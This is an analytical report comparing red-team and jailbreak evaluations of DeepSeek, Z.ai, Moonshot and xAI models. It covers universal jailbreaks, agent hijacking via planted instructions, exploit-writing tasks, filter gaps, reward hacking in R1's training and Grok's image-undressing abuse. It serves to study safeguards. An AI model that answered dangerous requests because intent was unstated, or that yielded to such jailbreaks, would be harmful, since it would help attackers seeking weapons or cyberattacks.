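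The scale is limited because it gives each model only one number. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. Models with the same rating can have quite different strengths, so they may not be equally good at, say, biology or hacking.

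There is also some dispute about V4 Pro's capability rating. DeepSeek's own figures showed it about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and pointed out that an independent index showed a steady gap between American and Chinese models where CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results. The dispute matters little here, because V4 Pro is at least about as capable as GPT-5 on either account, and GPT-5 had done well in the 2025 jailbreak test.

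### DeepSeek-V4-Pro: safe until someone attacks it

CAISI's May report on V4 Pro dealt only with capability and cost. FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, tested the model's safeguards that month. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent the model harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every plain request. The three jailbreaks they tried had overall success rates of 100%, 99.6% and 99.6%, and the model answered at least 98% of the jailbroken requests in every domain.

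The perfect record on plain requests is a real change from R1-0528's 30% in the FlagEval tests. FAR.AI's requests were different and perhaps more blatant, which would make them easier to refuse. Still, the result suggests DeepSeek had put some work into refusals, and the description of its models as having no safety tuning is out of date.

The jailbreak results are harder to interpret because Struppek and colleagues didn't test a rival model alongside V4-Pro. They also reported percentages without giving the number of requests, so we can't calculate a confidence interval.

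The jailbreak with the 100% success rate gives some evidence about DeepSeek's effort, because it was already public. Someone had shared it on social media for use on the previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. A developer that followed public attacks on its models and trained against them would probably have caught it. DeepSeek may have known about it and had other priorities, or may have tried to fix it and failed. Struppek and colleagues rightly allow for both when they write that any updates to the safeguards failed to address it.

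FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's official service, so the results reflect any filter DeepSeek used there. If there was one, it stopped almost nothing. These results therefore can't be excused on the grounds that the tests left out DeepSeek's filters, as R1's could be when testers ran only its weights.

The jailbroken V4-Pro also kept nearly all of its usual skill in biology, chemistry and coding while answering harmful requests. Its capability did not stop the jailbreaks from working, and it made the harmful answers more useful.

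### GLM-5.2 and its mixed results

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On the capability scale it was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6.

CAISI tested its safeguards in several ways, and the results differ so much that a single safety score would be misleading.

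The first test used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly stated malicious purpose. CAISI sent each request plainly and then with a jailbreak. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model, which made the test harder than in 2025, when it used a single common jailbreak. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, and so less useful to an attacker. With a sample of only 30 requests, though, even a model that refused all of them could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 12%.

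GLM-5.2 also resisted every hijacking attack in CAISI's final test. CAISI placed agents in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 public hijacking attacks. It used four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each of the 12 combinations, it picked the attack that worked best in practice scenarios and used it in the final test.

CAISI then used an automated system that searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part covered only one malicious task, hidden in one place, with five runs, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks. CAISI cautiously called GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

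The result was very different when CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. GLM-5.2 never refused during any of the ten tasks. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that uses real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model works as an agent for up to 300 messages.

A model could refuse the 30 requests and accept these ten because the 30 had an openly malicious purpose and the exploit tasks didn't. Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious and needs fixing, and a model that refused all such work would be much less useful to them. But a criminal can leave out the purpose, so a safeguard that depends on people stating their bad intentions is easy to get round.

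V4-Pro shows much the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking tasks in July 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the testing as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after a few repeat attempts. It had refused all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests two months earlier.

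Biology was GLM-5.2's weakest area relative to American models. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the test can't show how much they would help someone trying to build a weapon.

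### Filters on one side only

In these safety tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards on, including any filters for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 without such safeguards, using downloaded weights on its own servers. It didn't test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves.

CAISI said it wanted to test each model as people would use it. That is a sensible way to compare the risks of use, but the American models' scores combine the effects of safety tuning and filters, so they can't be used to tell which company did the better tuning.

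The problem is probably greatest for biology, where leading developers had strengthened their safeguards in 2025. Filters may account for much of the American lead in biology, but we can't determine how much from CAISI's results. In the ASTRAL tests, filters accounted for some of o3-mini's lead.

For the capability tests, CAISI instead switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. A model that refuses a hacking task gets no marks for it, so leaving filters on would have made the American models look less skilled than they are. This is reasonable, but it means that the American models' capability and safety scores come from different versions. GPT-5.5, for example, was tested for capability without filters and for safety in the version that the public uses.

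Comparing the open-weight models with each other avoids these problems, because CAISI ran all of them without filters. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are an especially useful pair because they come from the same country, appeared within a few months of each other, and are close in capability. The table shows CAISI's scores in per cent, with two American models for comparison.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
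|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (cybersecurity) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |

GLM-5.2 is at most slightly more capable than V4 Pro, except perhaps in cybersecurity, where CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks. The mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Yet GLM-5.2 answered fewer of the sensitive biological questions than V4 Pro and appeared harder to hijack.

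Such a small lead in capability is unlikely to explain that difference. A more plausible explanation is something about the two developers' work, perhaps that Z.ai did more safety tuning or did it better. Both companies are Chinese and both publish their weights, so neither fact can explain why one model did better than the other. But CAISI knew of no safeguard or hijacking results reported by Z.ai itself, and it didn't measure how much work either company had done, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to effort.

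The same reasoning applies to the phrase "Chinese models", which is common in coverage of CAISI's work. In 2025 DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer in the comparison, so readers could mistake any difference between DeepSeek and the American companies for a difference between the two countries. The GLM-5.2 results make that interpretation harder to defend.

CAISI's safety tests measure only what someone can get from a model by writing prompts. With any open-weight model, people who have the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as the minimum level of misuse that the safeguards would permit.

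### Models released after GLM-5.2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it more capable than GLM-5.2 at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

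Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2, but it showed no sign of refusing this kind of task more often. The assessment can't show whether the American models would have refused, because the institutes had turned off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. It also didn't test openly malicious requests, biology or hijacking, where GLM-5.2 had differed most from other models.

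Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity, about four months behind the leading American systems. Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks.

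Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 as well. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be luck. Anthropic also reported that fairly simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits when an open-weight rival looks dangerous. Irregular's finding of no refusals also suggests that the safeguards are weak, although Irregular's result comes from tasks where no one tried to get round them.

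GLM-5.3 complicates the claim that a developer's priorities determine its models' safety scores. Z.ai delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times. The delay suggests that Z.ai cared about safety, and testing the claim requires this kind of evidence, which is independent of the scores. Yet the released model accepted every offensive task Irregular gave it. Two weeks may have been too short to change much, or Z.ai may have been testing for other harms. It may also have decided that a model for programmers should do security work when asked, in which case the lack of refusals was a choice about which harms to prevent.

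## How did the early Grok models do, and what did xAI change?

xAI's record, like Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, gives us some evidence of a developer's priorities that is separate from its models' scores. Since August 2025 the company has published accounts of its safety work alongside several releases, so we can compare what it chose to work on with what outside testers found later. The tests of the early Grok models are much weaker evidence, because most of them came from companies that sell AI testing.

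### The 2024 chatbot and Grok 3

In April 2024, the security company Adversa AI published *LLM Red Teaming*, which tested seven chatbots against four types of jailbreak: language-based, programming-based, text designed to exploit a model's internal workings, and a combination of types. Three of the four worked on Grok, and three worked on Mistral's Le Chat. Two worked on ChatGPT, and one worked on Google's Gemini, with another partly working. Claude and Microsoft's Bing were each vulnerable to one, and Meta's Llama resisted all four.

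Grok therefore tied for last place, although, according to Adversa AI's *Towards Secure AI Week 14*, The Register reported that it did worst. That verdict has some basis, because Grok gave information on making a bomb when the testers simply asked for it, and Adversa AI didn't report this of any other chatbot. Failing a plain request is stronger evidence of weak safeguards than failing the three jailbreaks, but this was only one request. With only four attacks, one lucky result moves a chatbot's score by 25 percentage points, and Adversa AI said the comparison was not comprehensive.

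Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a more useful case because it was close to the best models of its time. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* that the model climbed the leaderboards quickly and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy placed it around the level of OpenAI's strongest models.

Accounts disagree on how Grok 3 did in Adversa AI's next test. Adversa AI says in *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* that every approach succeeded. Tangermann reports that three of four jailbreaks worked on Grok 3, all four on DeepSeek-R1, and none on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Adversa AI's account covers only three types of jailbreak, so it may have left out a fourth that failed. The company did not give the number of prompts or any success rates.

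Adversa AI's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, told Tangermann that the new models were "racing for speed over security". His only evidence for this claim about xAI's priorities was that the jailbreaks worked, so the argument is circular.

For its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit*, Holistic AI, which sells software for auditing AI models, tested Grok 3 with 37 known jailbreak prompts. Grok 3 blocked one, R1 blocked 12 and OpenAI's o1 blocked all 37. A language model first judged each answer, and people checked its judgements. The gap between Grok 3 and R1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok 3 did better than R1 in Adversa AI's test, according to Tangermann's figures.

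Well-defended models usually withstand known jailbreaks, so a model that fails 36 out of 37 has probably had little training against public attacks. Grok 3 and o1 were similar enough in capability for the comparison to be a counterexample to the claim that capability is enough to make a model safe, but the evidence is only 37 prompts from a company with a commercial interest.

Holistic AI also published totals for R1 and o1 on 237 prompts, which seem to be the 37 jailbreaks plus 200 plain requests. R1 gave 27 unsafe answers, 25 of them to jailbreaks, which leaves two to plain requests (1%). The same subtraction gives five for o1 (2.5%). In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 answered about a quarter of plain harmful questions unsafely, so Holistic AI's plain requests must have been much milder or its judging more lenient.

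### Grok 4 and its late safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It set records on several benchmarks, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported, but it came without a system card or model card, the report in which developers usually describe a new model's safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI. xAI said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details.

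Holistic AI tested Grok 4 that month through xAI's developer service, using 100 prompts in each of three categories. Its *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports unsafe answers to 90% of jailbreak prompts, 11% of ordinary harmful requests and 15% of overtly malicious ones. SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025) gives 100 as the total across all three categories, which is probably a mistake, since exactly 11% is hard to get from about 33 prompts.

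The sample is small, but 90 failures out of 100 still give a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. The bigger weakness is that the prompts came from a private library, so nobody outside the company can check how harmful they were or whether they favored some models. Holistic AI was also promoting its own services, since it recommended the kind of testing it sells.

Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 26 of the 200 plain requests, compared with two for R1 and five for o1. Holistic AI probably used the same 200 requests each time, since it describes its prompts as a standardised set. If so, Grok 4 did clearly worse than either.

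Microsoft was selling access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, so it had less reason to exaggerate the model's risks. But Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) warns customers that the model was "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same way. Microsoft found a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. This supports Holistic AI's ranking, but not its 90% figure.

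### A refusal policy in the system prompt

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the release. In it, xAI acknowledged that earlier Groks had been willing to "facilitate serious criminal activity" and easy to hijack through planted instructions. It had nothing to gain from admitting this, so the admission is better evidence about the early models than most of the outside tests.

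xAI's main remedy was a refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service gives a model before the user's first message. The policy told Grok 4 to decline requests that showed clear intent to cause severe and imminent harm. Because Grok 4 is a reasoning model, it could think through the policy before it answered. xAI also warned the model about jailbreaks in the same place and put filters in front of it for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

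These are mostly system-level safeguards, which xAI can add without training a new model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says xAI apparently added the instructions against misuse to the system prompt in late August. If so, the Grok 4 that Holistic AI tested in July probably lacked them.

xAI tested the result on thousands of harmful requests in six languages, with another model as the judge. The table compares its figures with those in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which appeared in November. Each figure is the share of requests that the model should have refused but answered.

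| xAI's own test | Grok 4, developer service | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Jailbreak in the system prompt | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 14% | 14% | 4% |

Holistic AI's 90% in July and xAI's 0% in August aren't directly comparable, because the two tests used different prompts and judges. xAI also published no figures for Grok 4 without the new safeguards, so the results don't show whether a paragraph of instructions fixed the model. Running Holistic AI's prompts again in September would have settled the matter. Microsoft's warning that month may describe Grok 4 without xAI's instructions and filters, since Microsoft told customers to add their own safety messages and filters. If so, xAI had added protections around the model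 but left the model itself about as easy to misuse as before.

Oddly, jailbreaks worked less often on Grok 4.1 than plain harmful requests did. A jailbreak may make the bad intent more obvious to a model that has been warned about jailbreaks. Grok 4.1 also did worse than Grok 4 on plain requests, in a test that xAI says it reused from the earlier model card.

xAI had set itself limits in a Risk Management Framework. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries" and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The LessWrong post calls these limits nearly meaningless and complains that xAI didn't say whether Grok 4 had met the first. The second is certainly generous. Grok 4 gave dishonest answers in 43% of cases and passed. If the plain requests in the table count as restricted queries, Grok 4 passed the first limit easily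 and Grok 4.1 with reasoning failed it, at 7%. xAI may have meant a narrower set of requests.

According to its later documents, xAI moved some of its safeguards into training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes training on examples of correct refusals, plus a fixed safety reminder placed before developers' own instructions in the system prompt. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company was training the model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then using reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests to teach it which to refuse. This is much more safety tuning than xAI had described for Grok 4.

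California's new law on transparency in frontier AI may explain some of this. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, says that it complies with the law. A company that publishes its safety plans because a state requires it may not have changed its priorities. The August model card came earlier, but it followed six weeks of bad press for xAI.

### The image tools in January 2026

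xAI's most public change to a safeguard concerned images. Users of X, Musk's social network, had found that they could ask Grok to remove or change the clothing of real people in photographs. No jailbreak was necessary. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* says that users had been doing this since the middle of 2025 and that it became a trend in December. By early January, Grok was receiving nearly 6,700 such requests an hour, and some of the images were of children.

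According to Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers by 9 January, and on 15 January it restricted the Grok account's ability to edit images of real people. The organisation regarded the first change as profiting from the abuse instead of stopping it. The limit on explicit images applied only where such images are illegal.

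The restrictions didn't work well at first. Common Sense Media's testers found on 15 January that they could still produce revealing fakes fairly easily, even with a free account, so the subscription requirement can't have covered every way of making them. Other users got round the limits with less explicit requests, or with software that hid which country they were in. X and xAI blamed users' requests and "adversarial hacking" of Grok. That explanation is hard to accept for the original scandal, in which Grok produced the images when people simply asked for them.

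Because xAI changed the restrictions on a tool already in use, this case could provide the comparison that the earlier cases lack, but nobody seems to have measured how often Grok complied before and after the changes. Common Sense Media gave no success rates and tested on the day of the second restriction, so we can't tell from its result whether xAI closed the gaps later.

If the dates are right, xAI left the tool open for about six months and acted within days once governments began to investigate, which tells us something about its priorities. The episode also suggests that a text safety score would not have captured the worst harm Grok caused that winter. xAI's reports on Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 give answer rates for text requests, and a model could do well on all of them while the image tool offered alongside it was producing undressed images of strangers.

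### Independent tests of Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5

Better tests arrived in 2026, and the first of them was rather favourable to Grok. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 requests for help with designing proteins. The requests came in groups of three that set the same task, first for a harmless human protein, then for one from a dangerous germ, and then for one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. The researchers scored each model with Youden's J, which in this case is essentially

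*J* = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by how often it refused, so it was unusually good at telling risky biology from ordinary biology. The researchers were mainly concerned with refusals that obstruct legitimate science and didn't use jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that Grok 4.20 was hard to attack.

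EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026), a preliminary ranking hosted by the University of Toronto, put Grok 4.20 eleventh out of 17 models and the older Grok 4.1 Fast fifteenth. Grok 4.20 was below average on this ranking but no longer an outlier. The scores were close together. Grok 4.20 scored 71, the same as GPT-5.3 Chat, and the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 81.

The most thorough test is less favorable to xAI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.5 in July for FAR.AI, the non-profit that had broken DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards two months earlier. They used 360 harmful requests, spread evenly over chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by randomly combining mostly public techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

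A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of the five areas. To save money, the researchers tried each one on eight requests first, then 24, and ran the full 72 only if it worked on at least half each time. None of the jailbreaks adapted to the model under attack. The researchers also sent every request ten times without a jailbreak and counted it as answered if any attempt got a harmful answer.

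| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The automated judge missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified, and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini may therefore be higher. The cost estimates are much less reliable. For Grok's cyber safeguards alone, FAR.AI gives $24 in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and $206 in an appendix to the technical report. The order of the models stayed the same under every method the researchers tried.

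Filters complicate this comparison too. Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before Claude could answer, so Claude's zero is not evidence about its training. Gemini is a fairer comparison for Grok in the radiological and nuclear area, where Google's service blocked none of the requests in advance and xAI's blocked few. That area had 36 requests of the more technical kind. Grok answered seven of them at least once, and Gemini answered none. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though a filter on Gemini's finished answers could have contributed.

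Grok 4.5 readily identified these requests as harmful. When the researchers asked it to classify all 36, it either labelled them harmful or declined to process them. xAI's service had blocked few of them beforehand. A capable model can evidently identify a request as one it should refuse and still answer it.

### Which harms xAI chose to work on

FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because the defences that would stop these jailbreaks are public and other developers already use them. That rules out a lack of known defences as an explanation. But Google also did badly, despite having plenty of money and safety researchers. FAR.AI inferred from the test results that weak security was a choice, which is the same circular reasoning that Polyakov used about Grok 3.

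xAI's own documents provide a way out of the circle, because the company explained in August 2025 which harms it was working on. It considered biological weapons the most serious risk and built filters for them, and it added filters for chemical weapons. For hacking it thought the refusal policy was enough. It did not expect AI to help much with radiological or nuclear weapons, since governments restrict the information and the materials.

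Almost a year later, Grok 4.5's safeguards were strongest in biology, where xAI had put the most work. Its service blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests in advance, and none of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal in biology. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks had still worked on the previous version, Grok 4.3. The service blocked about 39% of chemical requests, at most 8% of radiological and nuclear ones, and none about explosives or hacking. All four of these areas had universal jailbreaks, and Grok 4.5 gave the most answers to plain requests in the radiological and nuclear area.

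This is some of the better evidence that priorities affect scores, because neither Grok's general capability nor xAI's budget can explain why the same model resisted attacks in one area and not in another. Filtering didn't always match resistance, though. Chemistry had a filter, yet it was cheaper to break than any other area in two sets of estimates in the technical report's appendix, although FAR.AI's announcement lists cyber as the cheapest. Gemini also resisted every universal jailbreak in biology and failed in the other four areas, so the pattern may reflect industry-wide concern about biological weapons, or biology may be easier to filter.

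The wording of xAI's policy also fits the results. xAI instructed Grok 4 to refuse requests when the intent to do harm was clear, because a model often can't tell malice from curiosity. Half of FAR.AI's plain requests made the harmful purpose apparent, and Grok 4.5 refused all 180 of them. The 15 plain requests it answered came from the other half, which asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason. GLM-5.2 had the same weakness with exploits.

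xAI still presents a light touch as a virtue. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company says it does not restrict any "legitimate use case" and that the report's main purpose is to describe what the model can do. Some of Grok's willingness to answer is therefore deliberate. That can't be said of the universal jailbreaks, since xAI never claimed that help with explosives or chemical weapons was legitimate.

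### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7

Newer Grok models have not been steadily safer. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every area except biology. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not*, published in August 2026 by F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security, gives Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.2, compared with 70.3 for Grok 4.3 (higher is safer). Grok 4.5's security score is the lowest of any model on the list, while its capability score, 53.8%, is the highest of any xAI model so far. Claude Opus 5 was only slightly more capable, at 56.3%, but was among the five most secure models.

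F5's scores need caution because Grok 4.3's security score rose 54 points in a month, from 16.25 (F5 Labs, 2026), though the model was the same. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose only from 93.1 to 97.6 over that month, so a general change in the scoring doesn't easily explain Grok's jump. F5 may have changed its attacks in a way that happened to favour Grok, or xAI may have improved the safeguards around Grok 4.3 without releasing a new model.

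The latest version with a published safety score is Grok 4.7. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks it third, with a security score of 93.3, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, which covers a longer period, still listed Grok in September 2026 as the model family that attackers had broken most over the previous six months. Both rankings could be right if Grok 4.7 really is more secure than earlier versions. But the F5 Labs score is weak evidence of that, because Grok 4.3's score on the same test changed by 54 points in a month. FAR.AI's results don't cover Grok 4.7, since they stop at Grok 4.5.

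## Did training for reasoning weaken R1's safeguards?

To explain R1's failure, Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods (reinforcement learning, "chain-of-thought self-evaluation" and distillation) "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". If so, R1 became less safe as a side effect of becoming more capable, not necessarily through neglect. One reader objected in the comments that "compromised" implies damage, when DeepSeek may simply have done little safety work to begin with.

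Distillation can't be the cause, because DeepSeek used it to make several small models from R1, which left R1 itself unchanged. The other two methods turned R1 into a reasoning model, so the question is whether learning to reason makes a model less likely to refuse. Answering it requires testing a model that resembles R1 but lacks the reasoning training, and Cisco didn't test one.

### Where safety entered R1's training

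R1 started from V3-Base, a model that had been through pre-training but not yet through any safety tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company first used V3-Base to make an experimental model called R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one for correctness and format. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

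*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

*r* is the answer's reward, and *A* determines how strongly the training favours that answer. Training makes answers that beat the group average more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

Harm isn't part of the calculation. Two equally correct answers in the same format get the same *A*, even if one contains something dangerous. The training therefore neither rewarded R1-Zero for refusing harmful requests nor punished it for answering them.

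DeepSeek then made R1 itself in several stages.

| Stage | Training material | Safety content |
|---|---|---|
| First examples | Thousands of worked solutions in a conversational style | None described |
| First reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language | None described |
| Restart from V3-Base | About 805,000 examples, 78% of them mathematics, coding, science or logic | No separate category, though some general examples came from V3's training data |
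| Second reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | Reasoning problems | None |
| Second reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | Reasoning problems and general questions | Rewards for safety and helpfulness |

DeepSeek had 12,000 general questions about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness for the last stage, but the model probably saw only a fraction of them. Each step of the first round of reinforcement learning used 32 questions, and DeepSeek kept most of the same settings for the second. If it kept that number, 400 steps would cover at most 12,800 questions on all subjects. If it also drew each type of question in proportion to how many it had, only about 1,000 of those would have concerned safety. This is a rough estimate because the company doesn't give the actual mix.

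DeepSeek kept this phase short because of reward hacking. In the example it documents, the model's performance on competitive programming fell as the helpfulness reward rose. DeepSeek reports no such problem with the safety reward, which was used in the same phase. It may therefore have cut safety training short to protect the model's programming skill, although it could presumably have continued with the safety reward alone.

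Four hundred steps can still change a model a lot. Over the second round of reinforcement learning, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how much a judge likes a model's answers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. DeepSeek had focused mostly on reasoning in earlier stages, so the gain probably came mainly from the helpfulness training. Training a model to please users may also make it more willing to help with harmful requests, which would be a side effect of training for helpfulness, not for reasoning.

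### V3 and R1 compared

DeepSeek also made an ordinary assistant, V3, from V3-Base, so V3 and R1 share their pre-training and differ in the training that followed. R1 is much better at reasoning. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME and 36.2% on LiveCodeBench, about half R1's scores. If capability were enough to make a model safe, R1 should also be safer than V3.

The safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two models without DeepSeek's filter. DeepSeek staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched human labels on more than 95% of a sample. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek collected 2,232 templates and attached them at random to the same questions.

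*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic paper, reports a second comparison. The researchers gave both models 200 HarmBench requests and used Llama Guard, a model for detecting harmful text, to judge the answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers in each test.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's questions, plain | 17.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% |
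| HarmBench, tested by DeepSeek | 33% | 65% |
| HarmBench, tested by DeepSeek, with R1's reasoning hidden | 33% | 42% |
| *Thoughtology*, plain HarmBench requests | 18% | 30% |
| *Thoughtology*, HarmBench requests with jailbreaks | 66% | 72.5% |

R1 did worse than V3 in every row. The gap on DeepSeek's plain questions is too large to be chance, even if we count each question and its translation as one. Most of it comes from two of the four groups of questions. R1's unsafe rate was 28.9% on illegal behaviour, compared with 17.3% for V3, and 32.5% on behaviour that harms people, compared with 17.5%. The two models were about equal on discrimination. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal behaviour exceptionally well, but that is fair only when the filter is on.

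The HarmBench results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek reports safety scores of 67% for V3 and 35% for R1. It blames R1's lower score on copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, but gives no separate scores for them, so we can't check how much of the gap they explain.

Another of DeepSeek's figures suggests a different explanation. When the testers hid R1's chain of reasoning, apparently so that the judge saw only the final answer, R1's safety score rose from 35% to 58%. Much of the material that counted against R1 must therefore have been in its reasoning. V3 doesn't write out a chain of reasoning, so the comparison of final answers is V3's 67% to R1's 58%, a gap of 9 points instead of 32. The two explanations may overlap, since R1 could have recited some of the lyrics while reasoning.

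Harmful reasoning still matters because anyone who runs R1 can read it. DeepSeek's safety reward covered both the reasoning and the answer, so the last 400 steps evidently weren't enough to keep harmful material out of the reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* provides a better check on the copyright explanation because none of its 200 requests were about copyright. R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. The percentages for each category suggest that half of this difference came from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of 28 requests and V3 to one. Copyright therefore can't be the whole explanation, and R1's weakness extended to some of the most serious requests. Two much smaller models gave fewer harmful answers than either DeepSeek model. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave one, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave 27.

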